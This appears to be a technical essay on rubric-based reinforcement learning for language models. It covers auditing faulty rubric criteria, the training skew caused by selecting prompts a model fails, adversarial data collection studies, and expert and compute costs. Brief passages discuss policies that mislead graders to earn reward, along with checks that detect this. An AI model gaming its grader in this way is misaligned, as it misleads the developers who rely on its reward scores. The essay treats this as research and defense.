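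This kind of gap in the rubric hides headroom from any grader. The trained policy's answers could have been much more accurate and concise, but the rubric barely measured either quality. The developer has to add criteria, as in the methods that compare strong answers, and should expect scores to fall because the new criteria measure real weaknesses.

### Checking before trusting the headroom

An audit should start with the criteria that every model fails, since most of the faults are probably there. It should also include a random sample of criteria that models pass, mixed in so that reviewers can't tell which is which and don't know that a case is a suspected fault. An audit limited to failures can find only false failures, so it will tend to raise scores even if false passes are just as common.

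A second expert should answer the prompt before seeing the rubric, then judge whether each criterion is necessary, optional or wrong without knowing which models met it. The 18% and 25% figures for Humanity's Last Exam show how much the result can depend on the number of reviewers and the rule for resolving disputes, so developers should settle both in advance.

Models can help decide which items experts should review. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an auditing agent on 1,047 medical calculation questions and flagged the 279 that at least four copies marked as suspicious, before physicians gave their verdicts. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, flagged items with the kind of statistical model that Yazdani and colleagues use for criteria. On inspection, 81% of the flagged items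 had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the others. But in *JHealthBench-L*, a language model detected internal contradictions in the rubrics, while only the physicians caught criteria that were clinically redundant or too specific.

Stronger graders mainly help with false passes. He et al. trained their grader with reinforcement learning, which raised its agreement with people from 0.656 to 0.728. They also gave every rubric two extra criteria that check for attempts to mislead the grader. The deletion test from *MetaRubric*, which removes required content from an answer to see whether the grader still gives credit, would make a good routine check. A grader that fails this test is not ready to supply rewards, however well it agrees with experts on ordinary answers.

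A better grader does little to fix errors caused by a wrong criterion, because it only applies that criterion more faithfully. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), an emergency physician reviewed answers about hospital records without knowing which system had produced them. The reference answer was at fault in 63% of the cases where the automatic scorer had rejected a correct answer.

Some criteria will remain in dispute after these checks. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions with a note of the expertise needed to resolve each one. A developer can set a disputed criterion's weight to zero and keep recording its verdicts, so that it doesn't influence the policy while experts resolve the dispute.

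## How selecting for failure changes what a model is trained on

Even a hard dataset with no faulty criteria is a poor sample of what people ask. Most requests are routine, and a model already answers most of those well, so a developer who selects for failure throws them out. The result is distribution skew, a systematic difference between the prompts in training and the prompts in use. If the developer starts from real requests and keeps the ones that a model fails, each kind of prompt ends up with

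share of training set = share of use × failure rate / average failure rate

In this example, the average failure rate is 9%:

| | Routine prompts | Specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 90% | 10% |
| Failure rate | 5% | 45% |
| Failures per 100 requests | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of training set | 50% | 50% |
| Weight that restores the original mix | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Specialist prompts are now five times as common in training as in use. The developer can correct this by reweighting: multiplying each prompt's effect on the update by its topic's share of use divided by that topic's share of the training set. Routine prompts then count 1.8 times and specialist ones 0.2 times, which restores their weights to 90% and 10% of the total.

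But both topics still lack the 91 in every 100 requests that the model answered well, and reweighting can make the skew worse. Suppose nine in ten routine prompts are plain questions that the model never fails. The rest have an awkward detail, such as two medicines that interact, and the model fails half of them. Awkward routine prompts then make up 9% of use, 50% of the selected set and 90% of the reweighted one. The topic mix now matches use, but the training set still contains no plain routine questions.

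Weighting each prompt by one over its failure rate would also correct for difficulty, but no weight can restore a prompt that the model never fails. A prompt that the model fails once in a hundred attempts would count 100 times as much as one that it always fails, so a handful of prompts could dominate training. Even with the mild weights in the table, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 610 with equal weights, by a standard formula for weighted samples, (Σw)²/Σw².

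Selecting for failure can also change how often a particular piece of advice is right. Suppose 2% of people who ask about a headache need urgent imaging. The model misses half of these cases and wrongly recommends imaging to 1% of everyone else. About half of the prompts it fails on therefore call for imaging. If the model is trained on these prompts and can't tell from a vague description whether a case is serious, it will learn to recommend imaging far too often.

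### Why the skew might or might not matter

The argument that skewed training harms the policy has four premises:

1. Training on hard prompts also changes the answers to routine ones, because the same model writes both.
2. Some of these changes are for the worse. A page of caveats may earn reward on a complicated case and be useless to someone with a simple question.
3. With no routine prompts in training, the reward doesn't fall when the policy gets worse at them, so nothing corrects the decline.
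4. Routine prompts are so common that a small loss on them can outweigh a large gain elsewhere.

The last premise is arithmetic. In the example, cutting the specialist failure rate from 45% to 25% prevents two failures per 100 requests. A rise in the routine failure rate from 5% to 7.2% would cancel the gain.

One reply is that easy prompts contribute little gradient, since a group of answers that all get full marks has no effect on the update. Another is that skills may transfer. A policy that learns to check for drug interactions in difficult cases may also start checking for them in simple ones, which would improve its answers there too.

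The reply about gradients holds only while the policy keeps answering the easy prompts well. Once it fails them 5% of the time, about a third of rollout groups of eight contain both passes and failures, and training makes the failing answers less likely. Keeping easy prompts therefore protects against decline in the same way as keeping a saturated criterion in the rubric. The value of this protection depends on whether training on hard prompts causes a decline, which experiments would need to test.

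### Experiments on adversarially collected data

Before rubric rewards existed, Bowman and Dahl (2021) objected in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a benchmark dataset made only of a model's failures can leave out abilities that the task requires but the model has already mastered. They worried that a new model could score higher by making different mistakes instead of fewer, because the test would lack the examples that expose its new mistakes. The same gap in a training set would let a policy pick up new mistakes without losing reward.

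Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran the best-controlled test in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for each question that a live model got wrong or with no model. They built training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage, trained models on them, and tested the models on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. The table averages the 12 exact-match scores, which are the percentages of answers identical to the reference answer.

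| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 33.2 | 43.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 30.2 | 42.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 23.4 | 38.0 |

The middle row includes failed attempts to fool BERT, so it shows the effect of people writing questions to fool a model. BERT's score fell by 3 points and RoBERTa's by about 1. Keeping only the successful attempts lowered them by roughly another 7 and 5 points. Selection therefore accounts for most of the drop in these averages, although Kaushik and colleagues put more emphasis on the writing process. Some of the drop from selection may come from faulty questions, because a question with a wrong reference answer also counts as a success, and the team had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

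The skew shows in how the questions begin. Of 1,130 held-out questions written without a model, 148 began with "when", 220 with "who" and 416 with "what". Among the same number of questions that had fooled BERT, the counts were 50, 159 and 587. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so fewer questions about them fooled it. The skew helped on DROP, a test of numerical reasoning that was also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on DROP when trained on questions that had fooled BERT, and 24.4 when trained on standard questions.

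That experiment collected data against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers wrote statements about ten passages, and the model's task was to decide whether each statement followed from its passage. One group of workers had no model, one faced a fixed model, and one faced a model that the team retrained after every round. For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 statements on the same passages without trying to fool a model.

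Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the retrained opponent made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data. The better model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Each time retraining removed one of the opponent's weaknesses, writers had to look for another, and their statements became more varied in vocabulary and grammar than the standard ones.

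This result changes the overall conclusion less than it seems to. Wallace and colleagues kept every statement that other workers could verify, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their data resembles the middle row of the table more than the bottom one. They had also already trained their starting model on three large ordinary datasets. The adversarial data gave no advantage on two outside test sets, HANS and MNLI. Still, the study shows that having people write examples to fool a model can help on ordinary questions if the developer keeps the failed attempts and updates the model they are trying to fool.

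### From imitation to reinforcement learning

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce reference answers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, based on the results of thousands of models, and trained on one level at a time. Training on the hardest questions often failed to improve performance on easy ones, and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it made the model worse at the easy questions than before training. Kordi and colleagues suggest that Pikus's experiments on GSM8K, where training on the hardest tenth gave the best results, overestimated how well hard training transfers.

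The difference may lie in the training method. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on question-and-answer pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 23.6%, while GRPO on the same training set raised it to 74.0%. Training a model to imitate answers can evidently damage it, however easy or hard the problems are.

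*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares trained models with a linear approximation that predicts a model's outputs from the starting model's gradients. The approximation is accurate only if training has barely changed the model's internal representations. The KL divergence between the model and its approximation was 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained by imitation. If reinforcement learning usually changes a model this little, it should also do less harm than imitation to skills missing from the training set.

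The results on ordinary tests mostly support this. Pikus and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K problems of all difficulties. Phi-4 reached 92% after training only on problems it had solved less than a quarter of the time, 85% after training on all the problems, and 80% after training on those it could already solve more often. But an average over the whole test can't show whether performance on the easy problems fell, and the easy and hard problems in GSM8K are very similar.

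In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, trained a model on each, and reported scores for each level separately. After training on the hardest level alone, the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 97.5% of the easiest test problems, the same as before training, and its average over all levels rose from 79.0% to 81.5%. A smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 95.0% on the easiest problems and from 69.0% to 78.5% overall. Judging by the scores, each level had only 40 test problems, and the team used the same test to choose the best checkpoint. The levels also reflect how hard the problems looked to Gemini rather than how often the policy failed them.

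Training length seems to matter more than the choice of hard problems. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 512 steps on MATH problems of different difficulty. The table shows Pass@128, the percentage of test problems that the model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

| Trained on | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
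| All problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Of the three training sets, the hard problems gave the best result on every test. Compared with the starting model, though, they raised scores by only about a point or less on OlympiadBench and MATH-500, and lowered the Minerva score by about a point. When the team continued training to 2,048 steps, Pass@128 and the model's average accuracy on easy problems both fell, but its Pass@128 on problems the starting model had never solved kept rising. So the premise that hard training harms routine performance is true of long runs in this experiment. The harm to users would be greater than the drop in Pass@128, because most of them see one answer rather than 128.

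Hard problems can be harmful much sooner for a weak policy. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained small models on either all five difficulty levels of MATH or only the easiest three. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 36.6% accuracy when trained on all five levels and 38.4% when trained on the easiest three. Even on the hardest level, training on all five gave lower accuracy, at 12.5% against 14.9%. At 3 billion parameters the two training sets gave almost the same result, and the team expects the pattern to reverse for models above 70 billion.

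Three other studies help explain when hard problems are useful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that adding harder problems nearly always helped if the model occasionally solved them, but problems it never solved had unpredictable effects. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), models learning to multiply long numbers could build on shorter problems when the training set covered a smooth range of lengths, but gaps in the range left them stuck for long periods. Removing easy prompts can therefore slow learning on hard ones. On a counting task in *Learning from Less* (2026), models trained on mixed difficulties performed consistently at every level, while those trained on easy questions failed the harder ones.

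Average accuracy can be insensitive to these effects. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares rules for deciding which hard prompts to remove, with five training runs per rule. One rule removed more than five times as much usable training signal as another, yet the resulting models' average scores on held-out problems differed by 0.25 points or less.

These reinforcement learning results all come from tasks with checkable answers and probably transfer imperfectly to rubrics. Easy and hard mathematics problems both reward a correct result, and solving the hard ones usually involves the skills needed for the easy ones. Routine and specialist medical questions, however, can call for opposite behavior, such as a short reassurance for one and a long list of precautions for the other. Some rubric experiments can't show how training only on hard prompts affects routine answers. *Self-Rewarding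 Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), like the *EvoRubrics* experiments, trains on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tests on HealthBench Hard.

### The same skew in criteria

Revising criteria can skew a rubric just as selecting prompts skews a dataset. Two strong answers usually both cover the basics, so comparing them mostly reveals extra details that only one includes. These details tend to become criteria that reward mentioning them, which favors longer answers. As such criteria are added, the basics make up a smaller share of the score, even though they remain important to the patient.

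For example, the headache rubric has weights of 5 for urgent imaging, 3 for not driving and 2 for plain language. A developer compares strong answers and adds four criteria with a weight of 2 each: possible causes, painkillers to avoid, what the scan involves and when to see a doctor again. The table shows the scores of two answers before and after the revision.

| Answer | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
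|---|---|---|
| Short, meets the three original criteria only | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| Long, meets everything except urgent imaging | 5/10 = 0.50 | 13/18 = 0.72 |

Each new criterion is medically reasonable, but together they reverse the ranking, so training rewards the answer with the possibly fatal omission. In *Chasing the Tail*, the comparisons came from strong models that would rarely omit imaging. The policy in training is weaker and might well write the long answer.

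Careful weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Akyürek and colleagues' guidelines for their finance and law experts reserve weights of 8 to 10 for criteria that an adequate answer must meet, and 1 to 3 for optional details, but four optional details at weight 3 still outweigh one essential criterion at weight 10. Expert rubrics don't have to reward length, though. On PRBench, three models wrote answers nearly twice as long as the best-scoring ones. But those rubrics had not been revised through rounds of comparison between strong answers, and no policy had been trained against them, so they don't show what happens after revision.

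A developer could give credit for added details only when an answer meets the essential criteria. The long answer would then keep its 5 points for the driving advice and plain language and lose the other 8. The drawback is that early in training, if no answer in the group recommends imaging, none of the added criteria count, and the policy gets no signal from differences it might have learned from.

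### Reducing the skew

The most direct remedy is to mix unselected prompts back into training. In the example with routine and specialist prompts, a training set that is half selected prompts and half a random sample of prompts from use would be 70% routine, and the model would already answer about 45% of the set well. Most of the prompts it answers well would have no effect on the update at first, but they would begin to affect it if the policy got worse at them.

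In Kaushik and colleagues' experiments, mixing in standard questions protected RoBERTa's performance on that kind of question but little else. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 41.4 on a test from the original question-answering dataset. Adding 23,100 of that dataset's own training questions raised the score to 72.6, almost the 73.5 that RoBERTa reached with the original questions alone. On the 12 outside datasets, though, RoBERTa averaged 42.2 with the mixture and 46.6 with the original questions alone. BERT averaged higher with the mixture, at 29.3 compared with 20.2, but for both models, adding the same number of standard questions worked better than adding the ones that had fooled BERT.

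A developer can also set the proportion of prompts at each difficulty level. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a dataset for training models on images with rubric rewards, contains 36.1% hard examples, 50.4% medium ones and 13.6% simple ones. A model got the hard examples wrong in all eight attempts and the simple ones right in six or seven. The dataset has no category for examples the model got right all eight times, so even this mixture seems to leave out the prompts that would reveal a decline in what the model does reliably.

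Sampling by topic keeps every subject in the set. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes choosing 3,626 of 55,000 requests for a system that writes web interfaces. The choice depended on the policy's weaknesses, whether its current attempts differed in quality, and, without fixed quotas, which kinds of application the requests covered. But topic labels capture only the differences someone thought to label. A set with the right share of tax questions can still contain only long ones, or only ones written by professionals, and correcting the topic shares may magnify that skew, as it did with the awkward routine prompts. Sampling by topic and difficulty together is safer, provided each combination has enough prompts.

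Limiting the number of prompts per expert, as *Xpertbench* does, reduces the influence of any one writer but doesn't help when many people find the same weakness. Hundreds of workers wrote Kaushik's questions, but they still shifted away from dates and names because they were all writing against the same models. Having experts write against several different models would address this problem more directly. Even with a cap, the balance between fields also depends on which experts are recruited. *Xpertbench* has 329 tasks in education and only 75 in healthcare.

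To find out whether the skew has done harm, which these measures don't show, a developer needs a test set that wasn't selected for difficulty, ideally a random sample of real requests set aside before any filtering. The developer should break down the results by topic and by how well the starting model did, because gains on specialist prompts can hide losses on routine ones.

Such a test has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the routine failure rate from 5% to 7.2%, a developer who tests each model on a separate sample needs about 1,850 routine prompts per model. The required number grows quickly as models improve. Bowman and Dahl point out that distinguishing 98.1% accuracy from 98% takes about a hundred times as many examples as distinguishing 81% from 80%. Each prompt also needs a rubric that can detect a decline. If a rubric checks only a few basics, answers may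 keep earning full marks while becoming longer and less useful. Blind comparisons between the new policy's answers and the old one's would catch some of what such a rubric misses.

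## What each method costs in expert time and computation

Hard subsets use up finished items, adversarial collection uses up experts' attempts, and criterion revision uses up reading time or model calls. To compare them, a developer can work out the cost of a usable item, meaning a prompt whose rubric still separates the policy's answers:

cost per usable item = cost of writing and checking one item / share of items that turn out usable

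If items cost $200 each and a quarter are usable, each usable item costs $800. Faulty items raise the true cost, because they look usable until someone checks them.

### Published hours and pay

Published figures are scarce. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, calls the cost of having experts write rubrics prohibitive. Four datasets give hours or prices.

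*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human labor for 101 prompts that ask for long research reports. One expert drafted each prompt and rubric, a second worked with the first to revise them, and a third did a final review. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each of which took its author 10 to 20 hours. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) paid three legal experts $44.10 to $73.50 each per Chinese legal question, or about $154,000 for 872 questions. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing rubrics for the notes that an AI system drafts from recorded patient visits, and the team prices that time at $100 an hour.

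| Source | Expert time per item | Time per criterion | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, research reports | about 28 hours | 65 minutes | not given |
| Wang and colleagues, professional tasks | 10 to 20 hours, plus reviewers | 20 to 39 minutes | not given |
| Chen and colleagues, legal questions | three experts, hours not given | not given | $177 per question written, $237 per question kept |
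| Shah and colleagues, clinical notes | 18 minutes per accepted rubric | about 4 minutes | $29.50 per accepted rubric |

Expert time per item varies almost a hundredfold, largely because the material varies in length. The clinicians worked from transcripts with a median of 419 words, while one of the research systems wrote reports averaging 7,500 words. The totals also cover different work. The *ProfBench* hours include grading three model answers on every criterion, about 92 verdicts per task, and the *ResearchRubrics* total may include the time nine experts spent grading 303 reports. Checking the criteria takes more expert time, and *ProfBench* reviewers marked 41.4% of them as needing improvement at some stage.

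At $100 an hour, one *ResearchRubrics* prompt would cost about $2,800. The hourly rate is only illustrative, because the *ResearchRubrics* experts were skilled task writers rather than specialists in each subject, and their pay may have been quite different.

The last two rows also show how much a test of discrimination adds to the time or money spent on each usable rubric. Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if it scored the clinician's favorite note above the least favorite in all three gradings. A rubric took 9.5 minutes on average, but just over half of the 5,797 passed, which raised the time per accepted rubric to 17.7 minutes. *LexRubric* kept 649 questions after dropping those whose rubrics could not clearly separate the answers of three Qwen3 models, the largest about 60 times the size of the smallest. Answers from a single policy are much more alike, so a smaller share of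 these items would be usable in training, and each usable item would cost more than $237.

### Paying for items that the selection discards

Taking a hard subset of an existing dataset needs no new expert time, but a developer who builds a new dataset to keep only the hard part has to pay for the rest too. Keeping half of the items doubles the cost of writing and checking per kept item, and keeping a fifth multiplies it by five. If the criteria for the easier items are included, Akyürek and colleagues had experts write about 35 criteria for each task in the hard halves of PRBench. By the same count, the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench wrote 48,562 criteria, or about 49 for each conversation in its hard subset. Less is wasted if the developer uses the remaining items as the ordinary prompts that protect a policy from skewed training.

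The selection itself is cheap by comparison. PRBench required 66,000 graded answers, from 20 models that each attempted 1,100 tasks three times. No price is available for that run, but Wang and colleagues put one run of their benchmark with OpenAI's o3 at about $12. For illustration, 60 runs at that price would cost $720, while the authors' time for even half of the *ProfBench* tasks would cost at least $40,000 at $100 an hour.

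Finding the hard prompts first and writing rubrics only for those would take much less expert time, but a model's response to a prompt can't be scored until the rubric is written. Phan and colleagues avoided this problem in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions have short answers, so GPT-4o could check the models' attempts against the question writer's answer. For open-ended prompts, the developer needs a proxy for the rubric score that takes less expert time.

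One proxy is to rate the prompts themselves. Chen and colleagues started with more than 50,000 real questions about legal problems, scored them for difficulty, completeness, practical value and other qualities, and sent 622 to the experts. Writing rubrics for all 50,000 at $177 each would have cost nearly $9 million. It is unclear whether the ratings predicted which rubrics would discriminate. The final dataset has 473 of these consultation questions, or 76% of the 622. If the 473 include all 40 questions whose rubrics came from another benchmark, the share is 70%. Experts also wrote 250 exam-style questions without this kind of screening, and 70% of those remained.

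Another proxy is a rough rubric written by a model. In the clinical project, o3 wrote rubrics for about $0.02 each, so rubrics for 1,000 candidate prompts would cost about $20, plus the cost of generating and grading answers. The developer could then ask experts to write proper rubrics only for the prompts where the rough scores vary.

The evidence for machine-written rubrics is mixed. With early versions of the note-writing system, their rankings had a median correlation of 0.34 to 0.44 with a clinician's, compared with 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians. With later versions, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.46 with a clinician's and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians. About two thirds of this convergence came from the clinicians agreeing less with each other, as scores bunched near the maximum. A correlation of about 0.4 may be good enough to choose which prompts an expert should review,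 but it would miss many good ones.

### Expected attempts

In adversarial collection, the expert's time depends on how often a draft makes the model fail. If each draft succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expert needs 1/p drafts on average. If the model fails on one draft in ten, the expert needs ten drafts on average, but about a third of the time ten drafts will produce no failure. Experts learn from the model's answers, so their later drafts may succeed more often than the formula assumes.

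In the table, we assume for illustration that it takes half an hour to draft a prompt and judge the model's answer, and four hours to write and check a rubric.

| Share of drafts that defeat the model | Expected drafts | Hours if the rubric follows the failure | Hours if every draft gets a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 2% | 50 | 29 | 225 |

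Writing the rubric first protects against criteria that focus on one observed mistake, but it soon takes too much expert time. A reasonable compromise is for the expert to write the two or three essential requirements before running the model, and complete the rubric only if the model fails.

Here p should be the rate of confirmed failures, because someone has to read and reject the false ones. In *Adversarial NLI*, workers needed about 5.5 attempts per confirmed error against the first model and 12.4 against its stronger successor. Finding each failure takes more attempts when the model is better, even if workers have plenty of ideas left. Wallace and colleagues found that over 20 rounds, workers fooled a fixed model at a fairly constant rate, but their success rate fell when the team kept retraining the model.

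The published times and prices come from short questions written by crowd workers or similar annotators. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), a person working alone needed about 26 minutes for each question that fooled the model. Pairs used 46 minutes of annotator time per success and groups of three used 74, although the latter produced only five successes. *Models in the Loop* (2021) found that adversarial questions took longer than ordinary ones. Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of writing and validating an *Adversarial NLI* example at close to $1.00, compared with $0.64 for an example in MultiNLI, an ordinary dataset for the same task.

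Expert-written prompts cost far more, and prices per attempt are hard to find. Humanity's Last Exam drew about 28 attempts for each of its 2,500 final questions, and its prize fund averaged $200 per final question. Contributors whose questions were rejected presumably received nothing, so $200 is a poor estimate of what each question would cost if contributors were paid by the hour.

### Reading time and model calls in revision

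Experts who revise criteria spend most of the extra time reading. In a similar procedure, clinicians in Shah and colleagues' project reviewed a case, compared three to five notes, picked the best and worst, and wrote a rubric. By their own estimate, this took a median of 18 minutes. Revising an existing rubric should take no longer if the answers are about as long as those notes.

Revising criteria takes experts much longer when the answers are long. Grading one student research proposal against a list of criteria typically takes one to two hours, according to *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of such proposals and reviews. In *ResearchRubrics*, reports from OpenAI's system averaged about 6,300 words and those from Google's about 7,500. At an assumed 250 words a minute, an expert would need about 55 minutes to read one report from each system, before checking any facts or writing a criterion.

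Having a model elaborate the experts' criteria may save expert time, but it can also make the criteria harder to grade. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model add qualifiers and examples to their criteria, agreement between the automated grader and human experts on reports from Google's system fell from 0.76 to 0.56.

If a model does the revision during training, the main cost is extra calls, which depend on the method:

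- **OnlineRubrics.** Rezaei and colleagues make nine extra calls every time a prompt comes up: eight to compare pairs of answers and one to merge duplicates. With 1,864 expert problems and three passes through the data, that comes to about 50,000 calls. The control answers also have to be generated.
- **RARE.** Tian and colleagues make eight grading calls per prompt, and each revision adds one call to write the replacements and one to rescore all eight answers. They revised the rubric on about 31% of visits to a prompt, which raised the total from 85,504 calls to 92,176, or by 7.8%. Revising one shared rubric for each type of video added only 0.3%.

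These counts understate the difference in price, because a call that reads eight scripts costs more than a call that reads one. Each revision in *RARE* reads the eight scripts twice, so the overhead is about 62% when measured in scripts read, compared with 7.8% when measured in calls. The models also differed, with GPT-5.4 writing the replacements and Qwen3.7-Plus doing the grading.

Neither team reports a cost in dollars. Tian and colleagues report active training times of 40 to 106 hours for the three types of video, but no separate time for static rubrics, so how much time revision adds is unknown. Rezaei and colleagues report using eight Nvidia H100 processors, but not how long training took.

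Longer rubrics also increase the work of grading every answer. OnlineRubrics adds about eight criteria to an expert rubric, from 18 to 26 on average, so each answer requires 44% more verdicts. For general prompts, the increase is about 77%. *RARE* avoids this extra work by keeping the number of criteria fixed.

The price of those verdicts depends mostly on the grader. Judging half of the *ProfBench* data, roughly 3,700 verdicts, cost Wang and colleagues $41.46 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.50 with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, whose overall score as a judge was only 1.5 points lower. If OnlineRubrics graded eight answers per prompt at these prices, the extra verdicts over the whole expert run would cost about $4,000 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $50 with GPT-OSS-120B. Rezaei and colleagues grade a whole rubric in one call, which should be cheaper than the separate calls in *ProfBench*.

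### How soon the headroom must be bought again

Expert rubrics can lose much of their headroom in a single model upgrade. The clinicians took five months to write and validate the rubrics for the clinical note system, and its first four versions had median scores of 83% to 84%. The next version used newer underlying models and scored 95%, with at least a quarter of its scores at 100%. This removed about two thirds of the remaining headroom.

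Selecting a harder subset from the same pool takes almost no expert time, but it shrinks the pool. If a developer keeps half of the items and later half of those, the expert writing time per remaining item is four times the original. Finding a new adversarial prompt takes twice as many attempts each time the model's failure rate halves. Expert revision also gets harder as answers improve. One of the clinicians described searching for criteria that separate the best and worst notes as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

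Revisions made by a model during training saturate sooner but take much less work to replace. OnlineRubrics makes nine new calls at every visit to a prompt, while *RARE* makes two extra calls only when criteria saturate.

In *RARE*, the number of calls needed per gain depends on when the gain is measured. Each success in restoring differences in reward took about 2.6 calls when measured on the answers that triggered the revisions. At the end of training, the new criteria still had an advantage of about 10 percentage points over the old ones, and by that measure each lasting gain took about 21 calls. Those 21 calls probably cost far less than the $29.50 for one short clinical rubric, though the comparison is only meaningful if the new criteria reward something worth having.

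| Method | Scarce input | Cost driver | As models improve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset | Finished expert items | Share of items kept | Fewer items qualify, so experts must write more for each one kept | Faulty items make up more of the subset |
| Adversarial collection | Experts' drafting time | Attempts per confirmed failure | Attempts double when the failure rate halves | Ambiguous or untypical prompts |
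| Expert revision | Experts' reading time | Length and number of answers compared | Useful differences become harder to find | One expert's preferences become requirements |
| Model revision before training | Strong answers to compare | Rewriting and regrading, once per prompt | The policy catches up with the models that supply the answers | Criteria that separate answers without improving them |
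| Model revision during training | Calls to the grader and the rubric writer | Visits to each prompt and length of the rubric | Criteria saturate more often and need more replacements | Criteria drift, or the policy loses old requirements |
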